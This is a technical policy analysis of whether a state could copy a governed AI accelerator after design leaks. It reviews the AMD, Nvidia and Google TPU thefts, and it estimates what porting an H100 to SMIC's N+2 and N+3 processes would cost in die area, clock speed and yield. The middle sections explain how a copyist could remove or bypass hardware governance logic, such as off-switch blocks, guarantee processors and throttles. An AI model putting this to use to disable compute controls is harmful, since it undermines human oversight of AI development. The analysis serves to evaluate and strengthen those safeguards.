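In December 2019, someone told AMD they had test files for its current and future graphics chips. The following March, stolen AMD files appeared in five repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. They reportedly covered two of AMD's Navi graphics processors and Arden, the graphics chip for Microsoft's Xbox Series X, according to SiliconANGLE's *Internal AMD source files surface online after data breach* (2020). HotHardware's *About AMD's Navi And Xbox Series X GPU Source Code IP Theft* reports that the thief valued the files at $100 million and threatened to publish the rest if nobody bought them. AMD got the files taken down and said they were not core to the competitiveness or security of its products.

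The files were in Verilog, a language engineers use to write RTL, so in principle they were the most useful kind of material. But Pirzada's *Here's The Deal About AMD's Stolen GPU IP* reports that people with Verilog experience who had seen them said they were incomplete, described an isolated function and worked only with AMD's internal design language. Judging from the thief's screenshots, these people thought the unpublished files were similar, and that all the stolen files together were a very small fraction of what it takes to build a graphics processor. The experts were anonymous and their account suited AMD, but it is plausible because large chip companies build many of their own tools, and RTL may be of little use without them.

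The Nvidia breach may have been more serious. In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken a terabyte of data, including schematics, drivers and firmware. Nvidia confirmed that hackers had stolen proprietary information, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms Hackers Stole Intellectual Property As DLSS Source Code Leaks Online*. The source code of DLSS, Nvidia's software for improving video-game graphics, apparently leaked. *Nvidia Hacked*, from the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reported that other leaked material showed how Nvidia simulates its chips and weighs design decisions, and argued that this material could help Chinese firms catch up.

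Lapsus$ also threatened to release a 250-gigabyte hardware folder, which it claimed contained Verilog and full details of Falcon, Nvidia's control and security processor. If so, Lapsus$ had much of what a copyist would want, including the code for a part that governance logic might depend on. It is unclear whether the group ever released the folder or whether the design inside was complete. In 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's hacks, including the one on Nvidia. A state intelligence service could presumably get at least as far into a chip company's network.

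One of the group's demands was that Nvidia remove Lite Hash Rate, a restriction it had added to some gaming cards to slow down cryptocurrency mining. Lapsus$ offered to forget about the hardware folder if Nvidia removed the limit with a firmware update, according to HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak*. Nvidia didn't comply, but the limit was weak enough to defeat without manufacturing new chips, and within months the mining company NiceHash released software that got around it.

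### Google's TPU documents

The best-documented theft involves Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI accelerators Google designs for its own data centres. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied 1,255 internal documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, between spring 2022 and spring 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. During that time he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another, Zhisuan.

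The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists seven categories of trade secrets. The category closest to a chip design covers instruction sets, protocols, specifications and "implementation level details" for the TPU's main components, including its computing core and its interface to HBM. Others cover complete TPU and GPU systems, the software that manages them, and a networking chip. None of the categories mentions RTL, a netlist or a layout. Ding also probably did not steal usable design files, because he pasted material into Apple's Notes app and saved it as PDFs, and synthesis software needs the original code files.

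Ding therefore had none of the four starting points. With his documents, engineers could have designed a chip that ran TPU instructions, or used Google's ideas in a chip of their own, but they would have had to write the RTL themselves. *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that prosecutors said the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. That claim is more plausible for the supercomputer than for the chip. Zhisuan's proposed product was software for managing clusters. Ding's lawyer said Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

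In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese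 entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

### Have thieves manufactured a copy?

Other recent prosecutions have mostly concerned ways of making or testing chips. Taiwanese prosecutors charged former TSMC employees in 2025 over secrets from its 2nm process. Guy Galanti, a manager at an Arizona company, pleaded guilty in 2026 to conspiring to steal the design of a feature for semiconductor testing machines. He had sent photos and software to the operator of a Taiwanese competitor, who wanted to recreate the feature, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

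No published account of the AMD, Nvidia or Google thefts links the stolen files to a manufactured chip. This is only weak evidence that no such chip exists. A state that made copies for its own data centres would have no reason to announce them, and outsiders would probably need to obtain one to identify it. A chip firm could also have studied stolen files while designing its own accelerator, and the finished product might show no sign of it.

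## Taking the governance logic out of the design

A copy of a governed accelerator escapes governance only if its maker removes or disables the governance logic. How much work this adds to copying the chip depends on where the original designers put that logic and whether the maker has readable RTL or only a netlist or layout.

### Checks in firmware

A firmware check is the quickest mechanism to introduce, because it needs no new circuits. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that existing accelerators could get new firmware that stops the chip unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically authorises it. Secure boot, which checks the firmware's signature at start-up, would stop a buyer from replacing that firmware.

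A copyist could build in its own signing key, so it would hardly need to change the circuits. Most of the remaining work would be in software. That work could be substantial, because Nvidia's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control processors and the copyist would probably lack the source code for their firmware. Still, engineers can test a firmware change within minutes, while a circuit mistake might not show up until the chips come back from the fab.

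### One guarantee processor

In the flexHEG design, a guarantee processor checks the accelerator's work inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could be a block on the accelerator's die, a small die beside it, part of the memory, or a replacement for the network card. If it is a separate component, the accelerator die contains little or nothing to remove, and a copyist can leave the component out.

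Petrie and Aarne expect that engineers could treat the accelerator as a black box and fit the same guarantee processor to many types of chip, because all data and instructions would pass through the guarantee processor. But an accelerator that needs so little adaptation will generally also run without the guarantee processor.

If the guarantee processor were on the accelerator's die, the same masks would print both, so thieves couldn't divert accelerators before the processor was added. But someone who made new masks could leave the processor out. They would have to reconnect the data path and test it, which is real design work, but only on one block with well-defined connections. The copy might be slightly more efficient because it wouldn't have to encrypt its traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, would take the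 equivalent of about 3% of an H100's computing power. Without encryption, the copy couldn't join a cluster of governed chips that encrypted their traffic, but it could work with other copies.

A designer might try to make the accelerator depend on the enclosure, for example by encrypting firmware or tuning data that the chip needs and having the enclosure supply the key. Petrie and Aarne concede that this may not stop a sophisticated adversary, who would need to get the data only once, perhaps from one rogue employee.

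### Thousands of security blocks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes an off-switch that is much more tightly integrated with the rest of the chip. Each security block checks the digital signature on a licence, using a circuit of roughly 9,000 gates. Petrie estimates that a whole block needs under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 1% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

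Each block also does a small job that the chip cannot work without, such as adding numbers or sending a packet of data left or right according to the first bit of its address. The usage allowance is zero when the chip powers on, so the block does nothing useful until it receives a licence. Petrie would place the security transistors beside the ones that do this job, so that anyone trying to remove the security transistors would risk damaging the others.

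Petrie wants to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. The main adversary is a well-funded non-state group, such as a clandestine project with $1 billion. A more ambitious aim is to withstand a state with physical access to the chips. Petrie considers attackers who reuse old licences, route their computations around the blocks, disrupt the circuits with voltage spikes or lasers, edit the wiring, extract secrets or break the cryptography.

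Petrie also considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, and proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of the finished chips. That works if inspectors can get the chips, but a state making copies for itself would be unlikely to hand them over. Petrie's list of threats does not include a manufacturer who leaves out the governance blocks.

Redundancy is a strong defence against editing finished chips. According to Petrie, an attacker would have to disable most of a chip's 10,000 blocks without damaging the logic around them. That would take more than 5,000 edits per chip, or over 50 million for a cluster of 10,000 chips. In RTL, however, engineers normally describe a repeated block once, and design software places the copies. A designer who can read and edit the RTL can therefore change every copy by editing that one description, and every chip made from the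 new masks will have the change.

The copyist would still have to replace the essential functions that the blocks performed, and there might be dozens of different ones. The modified chip would also need a new layout and thorough verification, but anyone porting the design has to redo the layout and much of the verification anyway. With complete RTL and test benches, removing the blocks would probably be a small part of the port. Petrie points out that adding such blocks would be standard procedure, because modern chips already contain many blocks from outside suppliers. For the same reason, chip engineers have plenty of practice at replacing one block with another.

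### Working without the RTL

A copyist who has only a netlist or layout must find the governance logic before changing it. If the chip contains 10,000 security blocks of the same design, software that recognises one can search for the rest. The work therefore grows mainly with the number of different block designs.

Petrie recommends using several designs, so that one flaw wouldn't unlock the whole chip. Some would use different cryptographic algorithms, and others would use no cryptography and check licences against a large stored secret. Engineers could also draw several layouts from the same RTL. A copyist would have to understand each variety and work out the essential job each block did. If design software had also merged each block with the logic around it, the blocks might all look slightly different, and copying the chip would be much closer to solving 10,000 separate problems.

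Mistakes would have serious consequences. An overlooked block would have no licence and would make part of the chip fail as soon as it powered on, so simulation might catch it. A replacement that was wrong only in unusual conditions could easily go unnoticed until the chips were running real workloads. The copyist would also lack the original test benches, so verifying the changes would be a project in itself.

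Governance logic is hardest to recognise when it consists of ordinary circuits. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) simulated four ways to slow an Nvidia A100 by restricting its on-chip memory, such as by shrinking the usable cache. Some restrictions cut performance by up to 80% when they left an eighth of the resource available. The circuits are variants of ones chip designers already use and need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, which each store one bit. In an unlabelled netlist, they would look much like the rest of the memory system.

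But a copyist might not need to find the throttles, because they act only when triggered. A copy could contain all four and run at full speed indefinitely. Ma and colleagues assume that no adversary can alter the on-chip hardware, which excludes re-manufacture. A throttle that took effect whenever a licence lapsed would be harder to ignore, though the designers would then have to hide the licence check as well.

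Hiding governance logic also makes it harder to trust. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that deeply integrating a mechanism would make it harder to disable, but also harder for outsiders to audit and harder to move to other accelerators. They suggest putting the guarantee processor in dedicated blocks with a published design. This would reassure a rival government that the chip had no backdoor, but it would also show a copyist which part to remove.

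### Defences against an untrusted foundry

Most chip designers send their layouts to a foundry they don't own, and researchers have spent years trying to stop a dishonest foundry from stealing designs or making extra chips. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu, 2019) divides the defences into logic locking, layout camouflaging and split manufacturing.

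**Logic locking** makes a chip depend on a secret key that the designer loads after manufacture. In a simple version, each bit of the key controls a gate that either passes a signal unchanged or inverts it. In 2017 a laboratory at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus had a locked ARM microprocessor made on a 65nm process and invited attackers to break it. NYU Abu Dhabi's *First Chip Resilient to Hardware-Level Threats* (2017) claimed that nobody could duplicate the design, even with a finished chip. According to Knechtel and colleagues, other researchers had recovered keys from two variants of the locking scheme by 2019 without needing a working chip.

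This has happened repeatedly. In 2015 researchers attacked every locking scheme then known with software that uses a working chip's outputs to rule out wrong keys, often many at a time. Designers responded with schemes in which each test rules out only one wrong key, so an attacker might need 2^*k* − 1 tests to find a key of *k* bits. But each wrong key then causes very few errors. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) warns that some schemes make the exact key much harder to recover while letting a chip with a wrong key perform most of its functions. An accelerator with an extremely rare arithmetic error could probably still train AI models.

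Newer schemes may do better, but the evidence comes from tiny circuits. In *Revisiting Logic Encryption*, Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025) encrypt the list of gates itself and add a second circuit that corrects the output. They tested whether a neural network could identify what protected circuits do, which is close to a copyist's problem of finding governance logic. It scored 72% on unprotected circuits, 57% to 60% on two existing locking schemes and 26% on theirs. Their largest circuit had about 10,700 gates, and the H100 has nearly two million times as many, assuming four transistors per gate. They also assumed that the attacker had no working chip, whereas a state could probably buy one. Overheads vary greatly between schemes. One older scheme lengthened the slowest signal path in the test circuits by an average of about 470%, which would make an accelerator unacceptably slow.

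**Layout camouflaging** uses gates that look alike under a microscope but do different things, much like Zilog's traps in the Z80. According to Knechtel and colleagues, one camouflaged gate that can act as any of three types has 5.5 times the power use, four times the area and 1.6 times the delay of an ordinary gate. Designers therefore camouflage only some gates. If 1% of an accelerator's logic gates were camouflaged this way, the logic would take up about 3% more area and use 4.5% more power. However, researchers have worked out the functions of as many as 256 camouflaged gates in test circuits by comparing possible designs with a working chip.

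In **split manufacturing**, one foundry makes the transistors and another, which the designer trusts, adds the upper layers of wiring, so neither has the complete layout. The first foundry can guess some of the missing connections because design software tends to place connected gates close together. In one test on small circuits, researchers correctly recovered 87% of the missing connections. Knechtel and colleagues found no attack that had recovered every connection in a large industrial design. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) cautions that the basic technique may not be secure enough without further defences, and that its effectiveness is fundamentally hard to evaluate.

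A state with its own mask shop and foundry differs from the attacker these researchers usually have in mind. It doesn't depend on the designer for masks, it can study finished chips in a laboratory, and it may have stolen files from several companies.

| Defence | If the state has only images of a chip | If it has a stolen layout | If it has the original RTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic locking | The key is missing | The key is missing | Usually no protection, because designers add the locks later |
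| Layout camouflaging | Some gates are ambiguous | No protection, because the layout specifies the real gates | No protection |
| Split manufacturing | No protection, because the finished chip contains every layer | Part of the wiring is missing if the theft was from one foundry | No protection |

Logic locking would help most against a state that had stolen a layout, because the state would also have to recover the key. This obstacle probably wouldn't last. Every working chip needs its key whenever it runs, and if a whole product line shares one key, the state has to recover it only once. *Opening the Doors to Dynamic Camouflaging* (2018) notes that locking needs tamper-proof memory to store the key, and Knechtel and colleagues describe such memory as still under development.

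Camouflaging would be worth considering if the designer expected the state to have only chips it had bought. Splitting production between foundries would make a layout harder to steal but would help little once the chip was on sale. None of the three offers much protection once the original RTL has leaked, so a designer worried about a state copying the chip should probably prioritize keeping the RTL and its test benches secret.

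Keeping a governed chip's design secret would not help if the state's own firms had designed it. Under an international agreement, Chinese companies might build an agreed mechanism into their accelerators, and they would legitimately have the RTL for the whole chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists "secretly manufacturing powerful chips without the flexHEG mechanism" among the threats to such an agreement, and proposes countering it through production oversight, chip tracking and intelligence work.

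## Re-implementing a leading-edge chip on an older process

After removing the governance logic, a copyist still has to adapt the design to the state's own factory. Without EUV, SMIC would have to port the H100 to a process with larger transistors and wires, which would make the chip bigger and less efficient. If the chip became too large, no lithography machine could print it as a single die.

### The work in a port

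In the best case, the copyist has the complete RTL. Mapping the logic onto the new foundry's cell library is mostly automatic, but the new library may offer less choice. TSMC's N6 process, an improved version of its 7nm N7, has dense cells with two fins per transistor and larger, faster cells with three. A fin is a thin ridge of silicon that carries the current, so more fins make a stronger transistor. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on its N+3 process, which found only two-fin cells. Engineers porting a design to N+3 might therefore have no stronger cell to use where a signal arrives late.

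The copyist also has to rebuild the on-chip memory, which in an accelerator consists of thousands of arrays. Foundries and their suppliers offer software that generates an array of a given size. Some arrays have unusual functions, such as reading two values and writing a third in the same clock cycle. If the new foundry doesn't offer an array like that, engineers must design one or change the logic around it.

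Analogue blocks take the most work by hand. Each pair of wires in the H100's NVLink connections carries about 100 billion bits a second, and each HBM stack has 1,024 data connections. The circuits that drive these connections depend on the exact behaviour of the transistors, so engineers usually make a test chip to check the new versions. If the new circuits are slower, the accelerator gets data more slowly from its memory or neighbouring chips, however fast its arithmetic is.

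The designers then draw a new floorplan, which sets where each large block goes on the die. The old one won't fit because logic, memory and analogue circuits grow by different amounts. The HBM interfaces still have to sit at the edges, facing the memory stacks.

Every signal must then get from one flip-flop to the next within a clock cycle, which lasts 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) at 2 GHz. Timing closure is the work of meeting this deadline everywhere on the chip. A calculation that takes 480 picoseconds on the original process would take 552 with transistors 15% slower, and miss the deadline. Longer wires on a bigger die add further delay. The engineers could slow the whole chip to 1.8 GHz, move the gates closer together, or split the calculation over two cycles, which means changing the RTL and verifying it again.

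The chip also needs a new power grid. A die that uses 600 watts at 0.8 volts draws 750 amps through the same metal layers that carry its signals. Where the grid is too thin, the voltage sags and the transistors slow down, so a signal that previously met its timing requirement may now miss it. Thicker power wires leave less room for signals, which may force the engineers to move blocks apart and redo the timing work. They repeat this process many times before tape-out.

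All of this takes specialised software. Huawei cannot buy the leading American tools because it is on a US trade blacklist, but Ahmad and Wagner point out that it has shipped several phone processors on SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes with Chinese tools. So a lack of American design software would probably slow a Chinese port, but wouldn't stop one.

### How multi-patterning limits the layout

DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while EUV machines use 13.5. The best DUV machines can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. To print anything finer, the foundry needs several steps, called multi-patterning.

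In self-aligned double patterning, the foundry prints temporary lines 80 nanometres apart, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the lines' side walls. It then removes the temporary lines, and the film left from each one's two side walls forms twice as many lines, 40 nanometres apart. Self-aligned quadruple patterning repeats the procedure and halves the spacing again. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes N+3's fins this way, starting with lines 128 nanometres apart and ending with fins 32 nanometres apart. The lowest layer of wiring, with a spacing of 32.5 nanometres, also appears to need quadruple patterning. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nanometres, appear to need double patterning.

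These methods make long, straight, parallel lines, so a designer can't bend a wire around an obstacle or shift it a few nanometres sideways. The foundry uses further masks to cut the lines into separate wires, and the cuts can't be too close together either. For less regular patterns, the foundry can split a layer between two masks, putting features that are too close for one exposure on different masks. But if three contacts are all too close to one another, two masks aren't enough, and the designer has to move a contact or pay for a third mask. A cell whose wiring EUV could print directly may therefore need its wires rearranged as well as enlarged for a DUV process.

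The steps also have to line up. The latest DUV scanners from ASML, the dominant Dutch lithography firm, align a wafer to within a nanometre, while a model it may still sell to China is accurate only to within 1.6, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. The gap between N+3's closest wires is only about 10 nanometres, and a vertical connection has to land on one wire without touching the next. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* explains that errors at the transistor level tend to reduce performance gradually, whereas errors in the wiring can make yield collapse.

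### What SMIC can make

SMIC has shipped three generations of 7nm-class process, called N+1, N+2 and N+3. The table compares N+2 and N+3 with TSMC's processes. Cell height is the height of the rows that hold the gates, and spacings are measured centre to centre.

| Process | Cell height (nm) | Gate spacing (nm) | Closest wires (nm) | Rated density (million transistors per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
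| TSMC N7 | 240 | 57 | 40 | 91 |
| SMIC N+2 | 252 | 63 | 40 | 93 |
| TSMC N6 | 240 | 57 | 40 | 108 |
| SMIC N+3 | 228 | 57 | 32.5 | 113 |
| TSMC N5 | 210 | 51 | 28 | 138 |

The SMIC dimensions and the densities of N+3 and N6 come from Ahmad and Wagner's teardown. They calculate density from the areas of two standard circuits, weighting a simple gate at 60% and a flip-flop at 40%. The N5 density is their estimate for a future SMIC process that they consider on par with N5.

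N+2's density is estimated from its cell dimensions, assuming that it packs neighbouring cells as tightly as N+3 does. If it left gaps as wide as N7's, its density would be about 79 million. Huawei's chips support the higher estimate. One of its processor cores, whose design hardly changed between the N+2 and N+3 chips, shrank by about 22%. That is closer to the 18% reduction implied by the higher estimate than to the 30% implied by a density of 79 million.

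Descriptions of N+3 range from "7nm" to "5nm", and the teardown firm TechInsights has itself given different impressions. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) called N+3 a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm technology and "significantly less scaled" than commercial 5nm processes. A week later, its *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as approaching 5nm-class. Both labels have some basis, since N+3 is the third generation of SMIC's 7nm process and its density is about halfway between N7's and N5's.

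N+3 can look much better than that if it is judged only by wire spacing. Its most tightly spaced wires are about 10% closer together than those in the chips Intel currently makes on its 18A process. Ahmad and Wagner put this comparison in their headline and then call it cherry-picked. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* turned it into a claim that Huawei's chip has a 10% higher transistor density than Intel's, but Ahmad and Wagner put N+3's density 38% below that of 18A's densest cells.

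No newer SMIC process has appeared in a product so far. Huawei's latest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, came out in September 2026 with 55% more transistors per unit area, which Huawei says it achieved on the same process node (Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*). Huawei increased the density by stacking one die on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Each die is about 121 mm². An analyst who studied photographs of the dies thinks SMIC made the logic die on N+3 and the memory die on N+2, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026).

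TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) reports that Huawei puts the new chip's density at 238 million transistors per mm², up from 155 million in the previous one. Neither figure shows what density a port would achieve, because the new one counts two layers of transistors over the same area and the old one is far above the 113 million that Ahmad and Wagner calculated for the same process.

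They think a future N+4 could match N5's density using DUV alone. SMIC would have to shrink the cell height to 198 nanometres and the gate spacing to 54, and use quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer. Each change is plausible on its own, but they expect combining them to be harder than moving from N+2 to N+3.

### Is N+2 a copy of TSMC's process?

SMIC's N+2 is reputed to be a close copy of TSMC's N7, a claim heise online repeats. The idea seems to have started with N+1. In 2022 TechInsights found that SMIC had made a Bitcoin-mining chip on a 7nm-class process. SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* said that initial images suggested a close copy of TSMC's process, and TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* later reported many similarities. But Clarke's *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* reports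 that TechInsights' analysts also found relatively loose spacing between N+1's gates, fins and wires.

N+2 does not exactly match N7 either. Its gates are 63 nanometres apart, compared with 57 in N7, and its second wiring layer has three wires for every two gates, compared with one per gate in N7. Even a perfect set of stolen N7 files would therefore have to be adapted to N+2.

The port could still be easier if N+2 and N7 have similar transistors, because N7 analogue circuits would be a good starting point and fewer signals would arrive too late. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, would benefit because TSMC made it on N7. It has 54 billion transistors on an 826 mm² die. N+2 and N7 have almost the same density, so an A100 port should be about the same size and still fit on one die. An H100 port would benefit much less, because the H100's layout and analogue blocks were designed for a 5nm-class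 process.

### How big an H100 would get

Dividing the H100's 80 billion transistors by N+3's rated density gives about 705 mm², which would fit comfortably on one die. But real chips don't reach the rated density, because wiring, interfaces and other parts take up space. The H100 averages 98 million transistors per mm² on a process rated at about 138 million, or 71%. It is safer to assume that a port would fall short by the same proportion and scale up the original's area:

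- On N+3, 814 × 138/113 gives about 990 mm².
- On N+2, 814 × 138/93 gives about 1,210 mm².

The largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 mm². A straight port would exceed that by about 15% on N+3 and 41% on N+2.

This calculation treats the whole die as logic, but on-chip memory grows by a similar amount here. The smallest memory cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres on N5 and an estimated 0.026 on N+3, an increase of 24%. Memory arrays are about 22% larger on N+2 than on N+3. Most of the H100's growth would be in its computing blocks, because its 50-megabyte main shared cache is small. Ahmad and Wagner measured a 128-kilobyte array on N+3 at 0.0392 mm², so the arrays for the whole cache would take up only about 16 mm² on N+3 and about 19 mm² on N+2.

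Analogue circuits hardly grow on an older process. Their size depends mainly on components such as capacitors, the voltages they handle, and the spacing of their connections to the package. An HBM interface, for example, has to line up with a memory stack that stays the same size whichever foundry makes the processor. If we roughly assume that such circuits make up a fifth of the H100's die, the port would still be too big, at about 950 mm² on N+3 and 1,130 mm² on N+2.

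### Power and clock speed

TSMC advertised N5 as 15% faster than N7 at the same power, or as using 30% less power at the same speed. N6 is similar to N7 in speed and power use. The H100 draws up to 700 watts and runs at just under 2 GHz. If SMIC's processes matched N6, a complete port of the chip would draw about 1,000 watts at the original speed, or run at about 1.7 GHz on 700 watts.

SMIC's processes are probably less efficient than that. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's M1, a 2020 processor that TSMC made on N5, is 57% faster than the Kirin 9030's main core at a similar 4.5 watts. The M1 does 35% more work per clock cycle, so its clock must be about 16% faster, which is almost the gap TSMC advertised between N5 and N7. But a core that does more work per cycle generally uses more energy per cycle, so the M1's clock advantage probably understates the gap between the processes. If N+3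 needed 20% more power than N6, the full-speed port would draw 1,200 watts.

A copyist would probably choose the slower clock. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is the capacitance it charges, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. A slower chip can also run at a lower voltage, so its power falls faster than its speed. Reducing the voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 volts, as TechSoda reports Huawei did in its stacked phone chip, cuts the energy of each switch by a third. A clock of 1.7 GHz looks achievable, since the Kirin 9030's main core is rated at 2.75 GHz.

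### Cutting the design down

The simplest way to fit the design onto one die is to include fewer of the H100's 144 computing blocks. If the analogue circuits stayed the same size and everything else shrank in proportion to the number of blocks, an 858 mm² die would have room for about 126 blocks on N+3 and 103 on N+2. The copyist is assumed to switch off the same share of faulty blocks as Nvidia does and to run the chip at 1.7 GHz.

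| | H100 from TSMC | Port to N+3 | Port to N+2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of complete design (mm²) | 814 | 950–990 | 1,130–1,210 |
| Blocks on one printable die | 144 | 126 | 103 |
| Clock speed (GHz) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Peak computing speed, H100 = 100% | 100% | 76% | 63% |

These figures are optimistic, especially for N+2, because they assume N6's speed and efficiency. Even so, a cut-down H100 would be a useful AI chip. The copyist might recover some of the lost speed by removing circuits that AI doesn't need, such as the H100's units for high-precision scientific arithmetic. But each such change adds design and verification work and makes the chip less of a copy.

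Huawei made similar compromises in 2023, when it replaced its Kirin 9000 phone processor, which TSMC had made on N5, with the Kirin 9000s on SMIC's N+2. A straight port could have enlarged the die from 105 mm² to as much as 156 mm², but TechInsights measured the new die at 107 mm². Huawei owned the original design but chose to change it rather than simply port it. The new chip has a different floorplan and homegrown processor cores, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials*. Ahmad and Wagner add that Huawei went from three AI cores to two, probably to save space.

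### Splitting it between dies

The copyist could keep all 144 blocks by dividing the design between two dies. Each die would be about 500 mm² on N+3 or 600 mm² on N+2, plus the area of the circuits that connect them. Smaller dies also have better yields. The H100's shared cache already has two partitions, so the boundary between them is a natural place to split the design. But signals that cross a few millimetres of silicon on the original chip would have to pass between dies, so the copyist would need to design a very fast link and adjust the timing on both sides. Nvidia's own link between the two dies of a Blackwell chip carries 10 terabytes a second. At half a picojoule per bit, a link that fast would use 40 watts.

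Stacking the dies, as Huawei does in the Kirin 9050 Pro, would shorten the connections but also trap heat, which is a much bigger problem in a 700-watt accelerator than in a phone. Huawei describes LogicFolding as splitting the logic itself between layers, but a teardown showed that the phone chip's lower die is mostly cache and input-output circuits, according to *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026). The phone chip is therefore weak evidence that Huawei could stack two halves of an accelerator's computing blocks.

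SMIC could avoid the split if it managed to develop the N+4 process that Ahmad and Wagner describe. That process would match N5's density, so a ported H100 would be about the same size as the original.

By then the H100 would be even older. Nvidia's Blackwell has two dies, each close to the largest printable size, with a total area of about 1,600 mm². They are made on an improved version of the H100's process. By the same scaling, a copy would need roughly 1,900 mm² on SMIC's N+3 process and 2,200 mm² on N+2. That area would require at least three dies, and more likely four, since cutting each of Nvidia's dies in half would be simpler than dividing two dies into three. At full speed, a copy of a 1,000-watt Blackwell would draw more than 1,400 watts. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips also have two very large dies, but TSMC makes them on a 3nm-class process. In a port to SMIC, their logic would grow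 more than Blackwell's, while their memory would grow by about the same proportion as Blackwell's, because TSMC's memory cells have barely shrunk since N5.

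## Yield and wafer capacity at a foundry without EUV

An H100 ported to SMIC's processes would be at least as large as the largest die a lithography machine can print, and larger dies are more likely to have defects. The number of copies a state could produce therefore depends on its foundry's defect rate as well as on how many wafers the foundry can process.

### Why defects hit large dies hardest

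A stray particle or a badly printed line can ruin the die it lands on. If such defects fall at random, the share of dies with none is

*Y* = exp(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the die's area in square centimetres and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Because the area is in the exponent, doubling it squares the yield, so a process that gets 50% from one die gets 25% from a die twice the size.

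At 0.1 defects per cm², 44% of dies the size of the H100's (8.14 cm²) would have no defects, and at 0.3 only 9% would. For a phone processor of 1.37 cm², the figures would be 87% and 66%.

Cutting the H100's design into two equal dies raises the yield of each die to 67% at the lower defect rate and 30% at 0.3 defects per cm². This helps only if the factory tests the dies before joining them. If it paired untested dies at the lower defect rate, both would work 44% of the time (0.67 × 0.67), the same as for the single large die. Testing lets it discard the bad dies and pair the good ones. At 0.3 defects per cm², the same wafers would give more than three times as many complete processors with testing, before any losses in assembly.

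Spare cores also raise yield. Nvidia can switch off faulty computing blocks on the H100, so a defect in one usually disables only that block. If the blocks cover about half the die, only defects in the other half ruin the chip, and the yield of usable chips rises to that of a die half the size. Combining spare cores with half-size dies would give usable yields of about 82% and 54% per die.

Actual yield can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies defect-free than random scatter would. But some defect-free dies run too slowly or use too much power to sell, and the formula doesn't account for those losses.

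### How good SMIC's yield is

Each extra exposure in multi-patterning is another chance for a defect (heise online, *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*). SMIC does not publish its defect rate, so outsiders rely on rumours and inference.

*China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), published by the newsletter SemiAnalysis, cited sources in China as saying that SMIC's N+2 process had about 0.14 defects per cm², twice the rate of TSMC's N5 and N6. It dismissed claims of a 10% yield as nonsense. But a later SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), said SMIC's 7nm-class yields were poor, partly because Ascend dies are so large.

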